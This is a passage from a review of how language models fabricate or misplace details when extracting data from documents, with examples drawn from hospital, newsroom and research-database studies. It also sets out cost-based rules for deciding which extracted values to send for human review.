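Legal principles have no number or identifier, so an extracted principle must appear both in the judgment and on a list of 182 principles that two tax-law experts drew up.

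The experts checked 264 citations from 50 judgments and classed 31 as hallucinated. The filter removed 29 of those and 7 of the 233 valid ones, which cut the share of hallucinated citations from 11.7% to 0.9%, with a much smaller loss of correct values than the critic caused. But 12 of the 31 were classification errors, in which the phrase appeared in the judgment but wasn't a recognized principle, so the sample contained at most 19 fabricated details.

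Both hallucinations that the filter missed combined a number and a year from the judgment with the wrong court. The third test ignored the court to allow for abbreviations. Every such allowance for harmless variation lets some errors through, just as SafePassage's threshold of 0.6 does.

The filter also does not check whether a citation is relevant to the issue it is attached to. Even after filtering, the experts considered only about 73% of the citations relevant, and most of the others were real references from elsewhere in the judgment.

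### Errors that get past a matching span

Text matching fails most clearly when a value appears in the source but is entered in the wrong field. In *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) extracted 76 fields from Chinese records of vibration tests on satellite parts. The records give 65 g as the limit on how strongly a part may respond. They also mention emergency stops, but not the level that triggers one. The model Qwen-plus repeatedly entered 65 g as the trigger level. When required to quote its evidence, it quoted a sentence containing "65 g", so a check of the quotation and the number accepted the value. Only an extra rule that required words about aborting a test removed it. Wu and colleagues completed their field-specific rules after looking at the errors, so the rules may work less well on other records.

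Misplaced values can be the main error among extracted numbers. *VERDICT: Agreement Beats Pixel-Space Verification in Real-Document OCSR* (2026), a study of chemistry papers unrelated to the VERDICT of Harikrishnan and colleagues, compared 235 extracted numbers with the articles. Of these, 216 appeared word for word, and another 15 were in the article but had been extracted into the wrong field. A search for the number alone would have accepted all 15. In the sarcoma study, a span could also refer to a different tumour, the primary site instead of one to which the cancer had spread, or a period measured from the wrong starting point. The model gave the correct location of the primary tumour in only 27 of 39 cases.

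In *Every Edge Needs a Quote*, Duran, Tobler and Vallières (2026) found that judging whether quotations supported the extracted relations caught far more errors than fixed rules did. Their system reads websites to find out which hospitals use which software. It proposed 6,428 relations with quotations, and 1,615 of the relations were wrong. Fourteen fixed rules, including a check that the quotation is on the page, stopped 78 of the wrong ones. Two steps in which language models judged the evidence stopped 1,320, and 217 got through. The comparison slightly favours the model steps, because one of them ran before the rules. The reference answers also came from a language model, and a second model reversed 14% of them on review. Still, the gap is so large that checking whether a quotation exists can't be the main defence in a task like this.

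Some values depend on more than one passage. Suppose the Leeds notice had a second page stating that Judge Okafor hears all appeals in Leeds that week. Neither page alone shows who will hear Helen Marsh's appeal. A system that accepts only one continuous span would reject the correct name, so developers may allow quotations made of several pieces. Wu and colleagues, for example, accept a quotation with an ellipsis if all its pieces occur in the document in the same order. But "Helen Marsh … presiding judge" also meets that condition in the original notice, and it seems to show that she is the judge. A rule requiring the words "presiding judge" in the quotation would accept it too.

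Models sometimes join separate pieces of a page into one quotation, even when the prompt asks for one continuous passage. Duran and colleagues found this in about one quotation in eleven. The rate was 6% when the model reported one relation at a time and 15% when it reported four to seven. Their software replaces a joined quotation with all the text between the pieces, and a model then rereads the whole page.

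A planted detail such as "Ledsworth" passes all of these checks. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that requiring evidence cannot reveal errors in the source itself.

A misread value, such as the smudged invoice total, also passes if the check searches the recognition software's output. Replacing that software with a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, can make the mistake harder to notice. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* tested both kinds of system on pages with scrambled words such as "prbolem". In 59% of its errors on scrambled words, the small model olmOCR-2-7B restored the normal spelling. Two traditional recognition programs and Gemini 3 Flash never did this. Qwen3-VL-4B also misread the unaltered words around the scrambled ones up to 7.3 times as often as on clean pages.

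In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour with printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. When they altered characters on the page, all five vision-language models departed further from the printed text than either of two traditional systems. A source check on scanned documents should therefore use the page image or a separate reading of it. If one model both transcribes the page and extracts the values, comparing its two outputs will not reveal what it misread.

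### Correct values that the checks reject

Strict quotation checks can remove more correct values than wrong ones. Across ten runs, the checks in the satellite study set 61 fields to null, of which 53 had been correct. Most of the 53 had abbreviated or incomplete quotations. The number of correct values lost depended heavily on the layout of the records. When Wu and colleagues changed the table separators, headings and date formats, the checks removed 20 fields from one model's output, all of them correct. Asking the model again for the fields whose quotations had failed recovered some of the lost values.

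Sometimes the evidence is real but lies outside the text that the software searches. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026), which collects facts about plants and animals, found 90.1% of its 5.4 million quotations word for word in the species descriptions. More than a third of the misses came from a single field on trade restrictions, whose evidence is by design in another part of the database. Without that field, the rate was 93.5%, so it would have been a serious mistake to treat all the original misses (9.9%) as fabrications.

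An exact string search may also wrongly reject values that the text entails but doesn't state, such as "2026-05-14" for the Leeds hearing. Converting dates and amounts to a common format solves the easy cases. An entailment model can handle harder ones, such as "in person" for the hearing type, but any model that judges support will make mistakes. Assi and colleagues' critic sometimes rejected a correct relation because a phrase such as "an inhibitor of Protein X" separated the drug from the verb.

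The judging model's accuracy depends heavily on how much text it reads. In Duran and colleagues' system, a panel of five model calls voted on each relation after reading at most 6,000 characters around the quotation. The panel rejected 1,212 wrong relations but also 1,106 correct ones, often because the words needed to confirm them were elsewhere on the page. For example, a row of hospital names may mean little without the heading "Trusted by" far above it.

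In a smaller test on 266 pages, a model read the whole page whenever a quotation did not name both the hospital and the product. Adding this step raised recall from 36% to 81% and precision from 89% to 93%. The model accepted 162 of 176 true relations when it did not see the extractor's quotation and 141 when it did, perhaps because a weak quotation draws attention away from better evidence nearby.

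The reverse mismatch is a correct value with bad evidence. *CiteVQA* (2026), a benchmark on answering questions about documents, calls it "attribution hallucination" when a model answers correctly but cites the wrong part of the document. Rejecting the value loses a correct answer, while accepting it leaves the reader with a reference that doesn't support it. Asking the model for better evidence is a compromise, though it carries the same risk as the retries in the sarcoma study.

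### Why a span cannot prove that a value is absent

One sentence can show that a document names a judge, but confirming a null value normally requires checking the whole document, because the name could appear anywhere in it. In the Leeds notice, the sentence about the presiding judge is compatible with null, but it would be equally compatible with a signature by Judge Okafor at the foot of the page.

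Some source texts contain direct evidence that a value is missing. A tribunal may write that it has not yet assigned a judge, or a form may have an empty box labelled "Judge". A span can capture either one, although the judge's name could still appear elsewhere.

Systems that check only the values a model returns cannot find omissions. SafePassage can remove a falsely extracted judge, but it has nothing to examine when the model misses a real one. Incomplete lists are particularly hard to catch because every item in them can have a perfect quotation. Wu and colleagues deliberately removed one of three test directions from an extraction, and in another case recorded one aborted test run instead of two. The quotation check accepted both incomplete extractions. A second model's extraction revealed the missing items, but two models can also overlook the same thing.

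A model can search the whole document again for a judge, or software can look for words such as "judge" and confirm that every page arrived. These steps make an omission less likely but do not rule it out. They also require reading the full text for every empty field, which is a lot of work for a schema with hundreds of fields and a 300-page file.

Evaluations often miss omissions too. In the sarcoma study, the reviewers did not check the model's empty answers for missed information, so the 94.9% agreement is almost no evidence about omissions. Duran and colleagues' main recall figure, 71%, covers only relations that their extractor had proposed, so a hospital that the extractor overlooked does not lower the figure.

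## Fabricated details found in medical, newsroom and research work

Hospitals, newsrooms and research groups now use language models on their own documents, and several have checked the output against the originals. Most of the medical and newsroom tools write summaries or answer questions instead of filling in a schema, so they have more opportunity to add details. Building the research databases is closer to ordinary extraction.

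### What the hospital study's 12% counts

Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint in which Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarizes patients' notes inside a hospital's record system. They collected 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters in a group of seven hospitals and reported a hallucination rate of 11.79%.

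An automated detector split each summary into "atomic content units", which are roughly single facts, and judged each one. The 11.79% figure is the share of these units that it flagged, not the share of summaries. It examined 40,452 units in 671 summaries, or about 60 per summary, so the average summary would contain about seven flagged units.

The researchers developed the detector on 30 other summaries and compared it with physicians' judgements on the remaining five. It agreed with the physicians on 96.95% of 295 units and disagreed on nine, or about 3%, which is substantial when the detector flags only 12% of units. If the same disagreement rate held throughout, the true hallucination rate could be anywhere from about 9%, if every disagreement was a false alarm, to about 15%, if every one was a missed hallucination. Five summaries are also a small sample for judging a detector that the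 researchers then ran on 671.

Yesil Science concludes that nearly one in eight of the tool's clinical facts "was fabricated". This claim is stronger than its evidence supports, because Yesil Science does not break down the flagged statements by type. Some could be misplaced values, such as an old dose given as the current one.

The tool used only 5.8% of the available notes on average. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an earlier Epic tool at UC San Diego that also summarized only certain kinds of notes and had a limit of 8,192 tokens for input and output combined. Leaving notes out does not necessarily cause fabrication, but a doctor who sees no allergy in the summary cannot assume that the full record contains none.

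Bodanki and colleagues also regenerated 385 of the summaries, and only 37.9% of the new versions had the same meaning as the originals. Two accurate summaries can differ because they include different facts, so this figure doesn't measure fabrication either. Of the clinicians surveyed, 97.8% found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% felt comfortable relying on its output with little verification.

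### Smaller clinical studies

*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (2026) describes an invented number from a tool that hospitals in Taiwan were developing to prepare nurses' end-of-shift handover notes. When the model extracted vital signs, it sometimes returned an average body temperature that the record did not explicitly contain. Even if the model calculated the average correctly from the recorded readings, a nurse could mistake it for a measurement.

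The developers told the model not to introduce new values and required a nurse to confirm every note. They still considered the risk unacceptable, so the software now displays the vital signs directly from the record. They kept the model for picking out findings from radiology and examination reports, where it seemed more reliable. The study gives no error rate for either task, but the decision makes sense, because having a model copy a temperature that is already in a database field adds risk and little benefit.

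A 290-bed hospital in Japan used AI to draft discharge summaries for rehabilitation patients. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* (2026) reports 19 hallucinations. It classes 12 as errors of context, six as fabrications and one as a false causal link. Five of the six fabrications were major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment, compared with five of the 12 errors of context. With so few cases, that difference may be due to chance. Nearly half of the 19 hallucinations concerned physical function, which is central to a rehabilitation summary.

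An older study found many hallucinations but little potential for harm. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had GPT-4 summarize 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. The summaries contained a hallucination in 42% of cases, omitted relevant information in 47% and had no errors in 33%. The errors averaged 0.57 on a harm scale that went up to 7, and only three scored 4 or more.

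Hallucinations and inaccuracies were most common in the "Plan" section, which sets out next steps, possibly because a model can easily predict standard advice, such as seeing a family doctor within a week, even when nobody wrote it down. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the 42% figure is a poor guide to current models.

The errors in these studies all arose in summaries of ordinary patient notes, without the planted false details that Omar and colleagues used in their simulated cases.

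### Overstated interpretation in newsroom answers

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested three tools on the kind of document research reporters do. They collected 300 documents about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. They then asked five questions, ranging from the main arguments for a ban to a point-by-point account of one court case with page numbers.

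Each tool answered every question with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except ChatGPT, which accepted at most 100. One researcher checked all 40 answers sentence by sentence and found at least one hallucination in 12 of them (30%).

| Tool | Answers | Answers with a hallucination | Average number in those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-5 | 10 | 4 (40%) | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 6 (40%) | 4 |
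| NotebookLM | 15 | 2 (13%) | 3 |

The paper's results section swaps the counts for ChatGPT and Gemini. The table uses the counts from the paper's description of its method, which are also consistent with the reported total of about 36 hallucinations.

Most of these hallucinations were unsupported interpretations. In some, a tool described a document in a way the text did not justify, such as stating that an article was "written for a general audience". In others, it presented someone's opinion as fact. For example, it turned a senator's view, given at a hearing, into an uncontested statement about TikTok's dangers. Hagar and colleagues call this "attribution drift".

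But they go too far in concluding that models "don't invent facts". Their own results include several fabricated quotations. In another answer, ChatGPT presented a possible ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, although the document it cited contained no such claim. These are invented facts by ordinary standards, even if they were in the minority.

Attribution drift can also affect extraction. Suppose a tribunal's decision records that Helen Marsh's solicitor called a letter a forgery. If a schema has a field for "key facts" but none for who stated them, a model may return "the letter was a forgery". That value is a fabricated detail, as is a date given without the "possibly" that qualified it in the source. A separate field for the speaker could prevent the attribution error.

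NotebookLM's rate may be lower because it retrieves passages and attaches citations to its answers. Gemini received all 300 documents in its prompt, about 923,000 tokens. But ChatGPT also used retrieval, and the tools ran on different models, so the test cannot isolate the effect of citations.

The samples are also small. NotebookLM gave two bad answers out of 15, and the other tools gave ten out of 25. Chance could explain that difference (p is about 0.15 on Fisher's exact test), so the results only weakly support Hagar and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of tool matters more than the prompt. The question mattered too, since ChatGPT and Gemini both hallucinated at every collection size when asked to compare a court case with a newspaper article. Those five answers make up half of the two tools' bad ones.

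The tests took place in July and August 2025, and newer versions may do better. The researchers describe their findings as directional rather than as precise error rates.

### Errors in research databases

Researchers also use language models to turn published papers into databases. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (Shabih, Näsström and colleagues, 2026) describes one such database, PERLA, which covers solar cells made with perovskites, a family of crystalline materials. The main existing database, compiled by hand, stopped in 2021. PERLA uses Claude Sonnet 4 to extract data from newer papers and has added 7,816 devices from 2,582 publications.

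One of PERLA's two automatic checks relevant to fabrication searches the paper for each extracted number and deletes any it can't find. The search allows for different formats, so 0.548 volts matches "548" in millivolts. It also accepts rounded numbers, which means an invented efficiency of 21.3% could pass if the paper gives only "21%".

The second check uses physics. A solar cell's efficiency depends on three other measurements:

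efficiency (%) = current density × voltage × fill factor (%) / 100

For a current density of 24 milliamperes per square centimetre, a voltage of 1.10 volts and a fill factor of 80%, the formula gives an efficiency of about 21.1% under standard lighting. If the model instead takes a voltage of 1.15 volts from another device in the same paper, the formula gives 22.1%. PERLA discards an entry if the calculated and reported efficiencies differ by more than 0.2 percentage points.

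Each check catches errors that the other misses. The wrong voltage passes the number search because it appears in the paper, but it fails the physics check. If a paper omits the fill factor and the model calculates it from the other three values, it passes the physics check, but the number search usually does not find it. Neither check catches a complete set of measurements assigned to the wrong device. The formula also does not cover details such as the materials or how long each manufacturing step took.

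In the finished database, 99.6% of the model's entries satisfy the formula, compared with 82.2% of the older entries made by hand. This is not a fair test of accuracy, because PERLA removes entries that fail. Some older entries are also averages over several devices, which can break the formula even when they are copied correctly.

The claimed precision of more than 90% is more informative, but it does not measure fabrication. Shabih and colleagues tested the extraction on 101 solar cells from 20 papers. They calculated precision only for fields that had a value in both the reference and the model's output, so an invented humidity level for a device whose paper gives none would not lower the score. Precision also varied by field. Claude Sonnet 4 got 96% of current densities right but only 79% of the durations of manufacturing steps.

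Thirteen experts helped prepare the reference data, and all of them agreed in only 13% of cases. They started from values that an early version of the extraction system had filled in, which could have led them to accept some of its mistakes. Shabih and colleagues point out that using one model for every paper removes the variation between people. However, the model can still make the same mistake in thousands of entries.

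### What people corrected in a database on cold spraying

*HUGO-CS* (Price, Miller and colleagues, 2026) presents a database on cold spraying, which builds up metal by firing powder at a surface at supersonic speed. OpenAI's o4-mini extracted up to 144 fields per experiment. Software then flagged papers with broken output, missing fields, unusual values or signs of missing experiments, and people re-extracted the data from many of these papers by hand.

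The manual work added 1,148 experiments and removed 127, so missing records were much more common than extra ones. Many of the missing results appeared only in charts, and the model received only text. One check used a second prompt to count the experiments described in the paper's methods section. A large gap between that count and the number extracted was a sign of omissions.

The check for unusual values is less useful against fabrication. It flags results far from the average for the whole database or for the same type of alloy, which helps to find unit errors and misread numbers, but models tend to invent typical values. In one case, the check flagged a correct result for a pure aluminium sample that stretched by 60.3% before breaking, compared with an average of 4.7% for that material. It would not have flagged an invented value of 5%.

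To estimate the errors that remained, Price and colleagues manually extracted data from 20 randomly chosen papers that the software had not flagged. The model had returned 77 experiments from these papers, and 69 matched one of the 80 real ones. None of the extra records that Price and colleagues describe contained invented numbers. In one paper, the model split six experiments into 12 by separating strength from hardness, and in another it included two results from an earlier publication. These two papers would account for all eight unmatched records.

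In the matched experiments, precision for non-empty fields was 85%. Not all of the other 15% were fabricated. The model often filled in fields for additional remarks with information already elsewhere in the record, whereas people left them blank.

### Effects on later records and models

A fabricated detail can spread once it enters a record or database. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) examines AI-drafted accounts of hospital stays. A commentary on that work, *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* (Subramanian and Rosner, 2025), notes that confabulations remained even after people had edited the drafts. If such an account enters the patient's record, the next summary may use it as a source, and a source check would then find the invented detail in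 a genuine hospital document.

Errors can also affect models that learn from extracted data. *The Effects of Hallucinations in Synthetic Training Data for Relation Extraction* (Rogulsky, Popovic and Färber, 2024) covers a related problem. Developers sometimes give a language model a list of facts, have it write a text containing them, and train a smaller extraction model on both. If the language model adds other facts to the text, the list will be missing them.

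The researchers mostly simulated this. For whole documents, they compared two existing versions of a dataset, one with far fewer labelled facts. For sentences, they deleted labels, added unlabelled text from other examples, or had Llama 2 add facts of its own. The table gives the results on the better-labelled test sets.

| Training data | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with fuller labels | 89.9 | 68.8 |
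| Documents with many labels missing | 94.9 | 29.6 |
| Original sentences | 93.1 | 93.0 |
| Sentences with one label deleted where there were several | 91.4 | 73.9 |
| Sentences with unlabelled text from other examples | 93.1 | 73.0 |
| Sentences with facts added by Llama 2 | 92.6 | 91.0 |

The paper's main finding is that hallucinations reduced recall by 19.1% to 39.2%. These figures are percentage points, and the relative losses are about 21% and 57%. But both reductions came from missing labels, not from text that a language model invented. Llama 2's additions lowered recall by only two points, probably because most of them described relations that the extraction model was not meant to extract.

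In these experiments, the labels omit facts that are in the text, so the model learns to leave facts out. Training on a database with fabricated details, where the labels contain values that the text lacks, might teach a model to make up missing values, but the experiments did not test this. They are better evidence about omissions, which were also the larger problem in the cold-spray database.

Rogulsky and colleagues also tested ways to filter out bad training examples. Their best entailment model accepted about 94% of clean texts and, judging from its published precision, rejected about 90% of texts with added facts. The test texts were all short, and half of them were clean.

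The question is more pressing for PERLA, because Shabih and colleagues intend it for training other models and studying trends. They report that the traditional perovskite accounted for 96% of the iodide-based devices in their analysis up to 2021, but only 40% afterwards. If a model tended to fill in that material whenever a paper was unclear, the shift would look smaller than it was, and collecting more papers would not correct the error.

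### Why the rates cannot be ranked

It would be wrong to conclude that GPT-4's emergency summaries, at 42%, were less reliable than those of the hospital tool, at 12%. The first figure is a share of summaries and the second a share of statements. If each of n statements has the same independent probability q of being wrong, the chance that a summary contains at least one error is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

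If each summary had 60 statements and 11.79% of statements contained errors, nearly every summary would contain at least one error. For only 42% of summaries to contain one, the error rate per statement would have to be about 0.9%. This is only an illustration, because real errors tend to cluster and the emergency summaries may have been shorter. But the order of the two studies could easily reverse if both used the same unit.

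The studies also count different things as errors. Hagar and colleagues count an unsupported remark about a document's audience as an error, but PERLA has no field for such remarks. In Barrow and colleagues' test on refugee decisions, even a correct value counted as an error if the quoted passage did not support it. The rates were measured at different stages. PERLA's precision describes the model's output before the automatic checks, while the cold-spray test covers only papers that had passed them.

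Even for the same documents and questions, the ranking of tools can depend on how hallucinations are counted. In the newsroom test, ChatGPT and Gemini each had at least one hallucination in 40% of their answers. But Gemini averaged 1.6 hallucinations per answer, compared with 0.6 for ChatGPT and 0.4 for NotebookLM.

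## Choosing which extracted values to accept and which to review

Price and colleagues needed an average of 91 minutes to extract data from one paper by hand for their cold-spray database, while the model took 2.4 minutes. Extracting data from all 1,124 papers by hand would have taken about 1,700 hours, so they kept the model's output for most papers and had people redo the riskiest ones. Anyone who uses extracted data must likewise decide which values to accept and which to review. Detector scores help, but the best cut-off also depends on how much effort a review takes and how much harm an undetected error would do.

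### The cost threshold

Let p be the probability that a value is wrong, L the loss if the error goes undetected, and c the cost of a review. Accepting the value costs pL on average. If reviewers catch every error, reviewing the value costs c, so a review is worthwhile when

p > c / L

If a review costs $2 and an undetected error costs $100, a value is worth reviewing when its chance of being wrong is above 2%. A 5% chance of error means an expected loss of $5, which justifies a review, while a 1% chance means an expected loss of $1, which is less than the review costs.

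Reviewers also miss errors. If they catch a share r, the average cost of reviewing a value is c + (1 − r)pL, and the rule becomes

p > c / (rL)

With reviewers who catch 80% of errors, the threshold rises to 2.5%, because a less reliable review is worth less.

The rule requires calibrated probabilities. Suppose a detector gives each of 1,000 values a 1% chance of being wrong, but 5% of them are wrong. The rule accepts them all, with an expected loss of $1,000. The actual loss is $5,000, and perfect reviewers could have prevented it for $2,000. The detector's AUROC would not reveal this problem, because it measures only how well the detector ranks values by their risk of being wrong.

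Even after recalibration, Kumar's ExtractConf scores had an average calibration error of 3.4 percentage points, which is larger than the 2% threshold itself. Scores with that much error cannot reliably separate a value with a 1% risk of error from one with a 4% risk, so a company with a low threshold also has to measure the error rate directly among the values it accepts.

Calibration matters less when the reviewers' time is fixed. If they can check 100 values a day and all errors are about equally serious, they only need a good ranking to pick the 100 most suspect values.

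### Separate thresholds for values and nulls

Mistakes matter more in some fields than in others. In *BatteryLake*, Zhu and colleagues set a strict threshold for accepting a battery's chemistry and capacity, so people almost always review those values, and a looser one for descriptive details.

A fabricated value and an omission in the same field can also call for different thresholds. To check "David Renshaw", a reviewer at the law firm may need to read only one passage, but checking a null can mean reading the whole file. Suppose reading the file costs $10 and a missing judge's name would later cost the firm a $20 phone call. Reviewing the null is then worthwhile only if the chance of an omission is above 50%. A hospital could instead need a lower threshold for omissions than for fabricated values. If a missed allergy costs $10,000 on average, a $10 review of an empty allergy field is worthwhile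 at any risk above 0.1%.

Nulls are hard to score reliably. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on clinical notes drafted from consultations. They made pairs of notes that differed only in one error and asked language models to score both. Across eight designs, the models scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered content, but in 50% to 63% of pairs when it was an omission, where chance is 50%.

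The models detected omissions better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The most sensitive version found 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. Since it missed most of the notes with omissions, a company may do better to review every null in a critical field than to rely on a score.

Price and colleagues dealt with omissions by having people redo the extraction for whole papers. They chose the papers that seemed to have the most missing experiments, giving extra weight to measurements that were rare in the database. Raising the cut-off for redoing a paper saves labour but leaves more gaps.

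### Testing a threshold on local documents

A company can set its threshold using a random sample of the documents it receives, including bad scans and forms with blank fields. People fill in the schema for each document, and the company uses one part of the sample to calibrate the scores and choose the threshold. It needs a separate part to measure the error rate, because the error rate will tend to be lower on the documents used to choose the threshold than on new ones.

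The second part must contain values that the system would accept. Errors among flagged values are a poor guide to errors among accepted ones, because the detector chose the flagged values for being suspect. For the same reason, Price and colleagues estimated their remaining errors from papers that the software had not flagged.

If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in n independent values would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. A company that checks 299 accepted values and finds no errors can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. To make the same claim, it needs to check 473 values if it finds one error and 628 if it finds two.

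A good system can easily fail the smallest version of this test, which requires 299 values without an error. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass only about 22% of the time, so it makes sense to plan for a larger sample. Claims about individual fields also require a sample from each field, and claims about omissions require a sample of nulls.

These numbers assume that errors are independent, but one bad scan can cause errors in ten values at once. Three hundred values from ten invoices are much weaker evidence than one value from each of 300 invoices. When a sample contains several values per document, the analysis should treat the document as the unit. Fox and colleagues did this by resampling whole consultations to calculate the uncertainty of one of their results.

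The reference answers can contain more errors than the system is allowed to make. *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, a study of automated extraction from medical papers, cites a review in which single human extractors typically had error rates of 15% to over 40%. Having two people extract the data independently reduces errors but does not eliminate them. In the study's own audit, about a third of the checked labels for data sharing needed correction, largely because people disagreed about definitions. Labels this unreliable cannot be used to show that a system has "under 1% error". The company should define each field in writing beforehand and have someone reread the document wherever the labels and the model's output differ.

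People should label the test set before seeing the model's answers. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) followed this order to avoid automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. People extracted all the data, GPT-4 then compared it with the papers, and a person settled the disagreements. This saves no labour on the first extraction, but a test set is small enough to justify the work.

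The measure also has to match the decision it is used for. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) reports that 76% of a model's checks on application fields needed no human intervention. That figure includes wrong results that an evaluator would recognize at once, such as a misplaced digit. Someone still has to look at the results to catch these errors, so the figure does not mean that officials could skip 76% of reviews.

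### When to repeat the test

A new model, prompt, schema or type of document can change both the error rate and the meaning of a score. When Fox and colleagues moved from their benchmark to notes from commercial products, none of the thresholds still worked, although their best single prompt worked again after recalibration. Harikrishnan and colleagues' activation-based detector fell close to chance on one new type of document.

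Changes can also go unnoticed, for instance when a supplier redesigns its invoices. A company can guard against this by continually checking a small random sample of accepted values. At 25 values a week, it would have checked 300 after 12 weeks.

### Whether reviewers catch fabricated values

The cost rule depends on r, the share of errors that reviewers catch. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, measured how well people check extracted values. They asked 162 members of the public to judge values for five fields from three science news articles. About 30% of the values were wrong. A language model had made these up on request as "plausible but incorrect" answers, such as Alberta for a study done in Scotland.

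One group could open the full article. A second saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant. A third saw an explanation from a language model that had been instructed to justify the value, although the explanation sometimes gave reasons against a wrong value. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the values were wrong.

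| Reviewers saw | Seconds per correct judgement | Values accepted | Wrong values caught | Correct values rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three retrieved paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | about 81% | about 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | about 40% | about 2% |

The explanations made reviewers faster but led them to miss most of the fabricated values. Overall accuracy does not show this, because it was similar in all three groups (81% to 86%). Reviewers who saw explanations were also as confident as the others. For lists and summaries, reviewers were most accurate with the full article, probably because three paragraphs can leave out something important.

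These catch rates strongly affect how many fabrications remain in the final data. Zhu and colleagues calculate the remaining error rate as selective risk times coverage, which assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. In the earlier example of 1,000 values, a detector flags 43 of the 50 fabrications and accepts the other 7. If reviewers catch every flagged fabrication, only those 7 remain. If they catch 74%, about 18 remain, and if they catch 40%, about 33 remain. In the last two cases, reviewers miss more fabrications than the detector does.

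Wrongly rejecting correct values is costly too. If reviewers reject a share f of correct values, and settling each case costs W, the rule becomes

p > (c + fW) / (rL + fW)

With the retrieved paragraphs and a W of $10, the threshold rises from about 2.5% to 4.4%.

Reviewers in an office may catch fewer errors than these volunteers, because far fewer than 30% of the values they see are wrong. A study of 27 radiologists, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows how much trust can affect accuracy. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting categories for mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Reading a mammogram takes more judgement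 than finding a date, so the drop may differ in size for reviewers of extracted values.

Reviewers can catch errors much better when they know the facts independently of the document. The review *For the record*, which covers voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who was in the room can notice a wrong dose from memory, while someone checking a stranger's invoice has only the document to check against.

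The same review suggests that omissions are particularly hard for people to spot. But Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, so people may not share the models' weakness.

People and models seem to make different mistakes. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) compared them on 49 ultrasound reports, using a schema of 185 fields, and found that their errors were complementary. It recommends automated checks for mechanical errors and human review for fields that depend on interpretation.

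Replacing the human reviewer with a model is risky. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers planted errors in data that people had extracted and asked a model to check it. The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. When the researchers swapped columns and rows, which put wrong data in 40 cells, the model did not notice and cited page numbers in support of the wrong data.

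A company can test its own reviewers in a similar way. It can plant plausible wrong values in the review queue, count how many the reviewers catch, and remove any they miss before anyone uses the data.

### How readers respond to highlights and hedges

Many extraction tools highlight the passage that supposedly supports a value. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, tested a related design on 63 students, who had up to two minutes to judge whether a model's answer to a mathematics or reading question was right. For some students, the model added highlights that linked facts in its answer to facts in the question. These students took about 25% less time and correctly judged 84% of the right answers, compared with 79% for students without highlights. However, they correctly judged only 55% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% for students without highlights.

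If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, highlights would reduce wrongly rejected answers from about 201 to 147 but increase missed errors from 14 to 23. Overall accuracy would improve, as Nguyen and colleagues estimate for realistic data. But the highlights could still do more harm than good for a company that loses far more from a missed error than from a false alarm. The students' results varied widely, and their task was not extraction. Still, a highlighted span may reassure someone reviewing extracted values in the same way, even if it does not support the value.

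Hedges can make readers more careful. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim et al., 2024) found that first-person hedges reduced overreliance on a model and improved users' judgements, according to *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025). *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that impersonal wording such as "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. However, hedges can direct attention to the right values only if the model hedges mainly when it is wrong, and most models do so only weakly.

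Villavicencio and colleagues tested more detailed signals. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. Shading each word by its token probability raised agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0% but did not improve accuracy. Another version showed a confidence score for each step of the reasoning. With these scores, people opened a source link in 32% of cases, down from 56%, and searched the web less. They seem to have relied on the scores instead of checking.

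Do and Geyer compared highlighting doubtful text with hiding it. In their experiment, 148 IBM employees read AI-written biographies in which 43% of the facts were wrong, then judged whether a statement was correct.

| Treatment of doubtful text | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| No marking | 78% |
| Highlighted | 66% |
| Removed, with a mark in its place | 86% |
| Made vaguer | 90% |

Both ways of hiding the text did significantly better than highlighting it. But the researchers used human labels to decide what to hide, so they hid exactly the false facts. A real detector would also hide some correct facts and miss some false ones.

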